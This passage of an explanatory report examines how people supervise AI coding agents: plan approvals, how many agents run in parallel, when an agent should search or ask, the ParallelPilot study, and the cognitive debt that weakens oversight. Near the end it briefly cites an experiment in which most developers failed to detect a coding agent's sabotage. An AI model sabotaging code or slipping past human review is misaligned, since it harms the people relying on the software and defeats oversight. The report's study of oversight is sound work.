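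People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of those plans may have been poor, so this figure doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch, but it does show that they aren't approving plans automatically. Plans come up far less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

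### How many agents people run at once

Most people still use one agent at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many Codex agents each user ran at once in the week before June 11, 2026, treating agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds. That week, 63.9% of people with individual accounts and 67.4% of those with accounts through an organisation never ran two agents at once. More than 10% of users ran three or more at once at some point.

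OpenAI's own staff work very differently. Only 10.7% of them stuck to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. These employees have unlimited use of the product and know it unusually well, so their habits may show where other companies are heading but aren't representative of those companies.

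The numbers elsewhere may be low partly because turns are short. If an agent works for 45 seconds, the median in Claude Code, and the user needs 90 seconds to read the result and reply, the formula that Cummings and Mitchell examined for drones gives 1.5 agents per person (45 ÷ 90 + 1). If the agent works for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the number rises to four. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length to over 45 minutes, although they later became somewhat shorter.

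Permission requests would cancel much of this gain by breaking long turns into short ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes command-by-command review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Supervising several agents can be tiring even without such review. *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (Axios, 2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast-moving agents.

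### When an agent should search, ask or keep working

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how several agents should share one person's attention. In its main example, a purchasing manager has one agent for each purchase. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not be in the records of earlier orders.

In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. While a question is open, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and the manager's time.

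An agent that searches without success should become less hopeful. Let p be the chance that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success, the second 0.21 and the third 0.14. Among 100 such agents, the records would contain the answer for 60, and the first search would find it for 30. Of the 70 agents still searching, 30 would have an answer to find, and the second search would find it for 15, or 21% of the 70. That leaves 55 agents, 15 of whom can still succeed, and the third search would find the answer for half of those 15, or 14% of the 55.

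An agent that has asked its manager a question can keep searching for the answer while it waits. Suppose it has no other work, each period of delay is a loss of 1, the manager's answer is a loss of another 1, and each search is a loss of 0.1. The manager is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods and a successful search saves 3 in total. Another search is therefore worth trying if its chance of success is above 3.3%. That chance is 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop after the fifth.

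An agent with other work to do may do better to ask earlier, although it seems less in need of help. Here is a simplified example in which a search takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, the manager answers within ten minutes, and an interruption is as costly as 15 minutes of delay:

| | Average delay | Average cost of interruptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work: ask at once | 10 | 15 | 25 |
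| No other work: search first | 15 | 7.5 | **22.5** |
| Ten minutes of other work: ask at once | 10 | 15 | **25** |
| Ten minutes of other work: search first | 20 | 7.5 | 27.5 |

The agent with other work can do it while the manager answers, so waiting adds no time. If it searches first, the other work is delayed, and the task takes 20 minutes whether or not the search succeeds. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask. Being able to withdraw a question can also make it better to ask early, because the agent can keep searching after it asks.

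### Whose question to answer first

A simple way to choose among several waiting questions is to score each one by its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer, then take the one with the highest score. Fleet-DAgger ranks robots in a similar way. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on the agent's own task can always be right.

Their proof uses three agents that have finished their other work and a manager who is always available:

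| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. When C joins them, the manager should answer B first, for 7.36 instead of 7.65. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score calculated separately for each agent would still put A ahead, which is the wrong order once C is there. While the manager answers B, A can search and will probably succeed, which leaves the manager free for C. With only two agents, this isn't worth the risk that the most urgent task has to wait.

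An exact solution soon becomes impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the penalty for each task as if its agent had a manager to itself, then adds the extra penalty from each pair of tasks sharing one. For example, suppose two agents can only wait and the manager is available half the time. The agent with the less urgent task waits two extra periods, so if the penalty for its delay is 1 per period, sharing adds a penalty of 2. In each period, the program chooses the action with the lowest estimated total.

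In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible solution. These are its average savings over three common rules:

| Rule | Saving |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |

Very little of this benefit comes from coordinating the agents. A policy that weighs searching, asking and working for each agent, but ignores that they share a manager, has a cost only about 1% higher than the full policy. For someone with three or four agents, a sensible rule for each agent achieves nearly all of the benefit. Coordination matters more in large groups, where it reduces the cost by 12.1% with 48 tasks.

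Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on real language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. Coordination helped most when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, saving 11.2% on average, but the savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

The model assumes that every answer is correct, as HiL-Bench does, and that agents never guess. It also treats searches as independent, so it leaves out events that make every agent ask at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. Real people also often answer several questions in a row after a meeting, and they don't always notice that an agent has asked one.

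### Keeping track of parallel agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents. Eight usually had three running at once. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort, and some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer they didn't know it needed. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response but were also the signals people missed most consistently. One person returned to the first window and couldn't remember what they had told that agent to do.

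Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, to reduce these problems. It works out which tasks can safely run in parallel, keeps a summary of each agent's work, and shows every agent on one screen as a card that blinks if the agent needs attention. Sixteen other people from the company tried it. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it.

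| | Without the tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Effort of tracking agents, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

People completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or think that their interventions succeeded significantly more often. The tool showed them which agent needed help, but they still had to work out what to tell it. Nobody in the experiment had to review the code or merge the agents' changes, which is much of the hardest part of supervision. Including that work would probably have made the gain in speed smaller.

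### What people understand of code that an agent wrote

A person needs to know something about the work to correct an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still acquire that knowledge when an agent writes the code. In the study, 54 computer science students built a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code, then added new features to the game without the agent.

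The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions. They were about as good as the others at adding features, because they had better code to start from. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who used the agent did worse at this. They also rated their own understanding as weaker, but still preferred working with an agent.

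Within the agent group, the way students reviewed changes made a difference:

| How they handled the agent's changes | Students | Score on questions about their code | Score on an earlier test of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept prompting, which accepted changes automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Edited or rejected changes | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
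| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Some students appear in more than one row. Those who reviewed their code file by file understood it best, but there were only seven of them and they also knew more at the start, so careful review may explain only part of their lead. They still scored below the average of the students who had written their own code.

The participants were students working on one small project, and the model was GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date. The questions partly tested memory, since students saw only fragments of their code while they answered. Professionals who already know a large project may lose less understanding. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies measure how well people understand particular pieces of software.

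### Whether being able to intervene is enough

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with dangerous commands strongly supports the claim about approvals. There is also some evidence for the claim about effective oversight. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved in those months, so the drop in interventions may not have caused the higher success rate, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

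The objection to this arrangement is that people gradually lose the knowledge they need to intervene well. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls this *cognitive debt*, a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. People learn how code works by writing it, even when it is messy, and may not learn this if they accept an agent's code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners, found that the loss can go unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass.

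Knowledge of the task seems to matter when a Claude Code session runs into trouble. In such sessions, users rated as novices at the task reached a verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic used Claude to rate users' expertise, taking into account whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

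But expertise here means knowing the task rather than the code. An accountant who tells Claude exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert, even without programming experience. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. This is good evidence for Anthropic's view in cases where a mistake shows up in the result. The accountant will notice a wrong total, but probably not that the script has left the company's payroll open to anyone on the internet. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

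One person cannot read everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140–200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20–40. Suppose an agent spends a tenth of its time writing, at 170 lines a minute, and a developer reads 30. The developer could then keep up with fewer than two agents, and only by reading full time. Each additional agent reduces the share of the code that the supervisor understands, however well a dashboard shows what the agents are doing.

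Being able to intervene is therefore a better standard than approving every command, but people also need to maintain the knowledge that intervening requires. They could leave routine commands to an automated checker and focus on plans and on code whose failures tests would miss. Some of the teams in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* limit the size of each change or require developers to show that they understand it before merging it. These measures slow the agents down, which is a drawback for a company that bought them for speed.

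By contrast, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who no longer understand the code well enough to find a bug, so they have an agent diagnose and repair it and rely on tests to check the repair. They can still stop the agent at any time, but they depend on it to tell them what went wrong.
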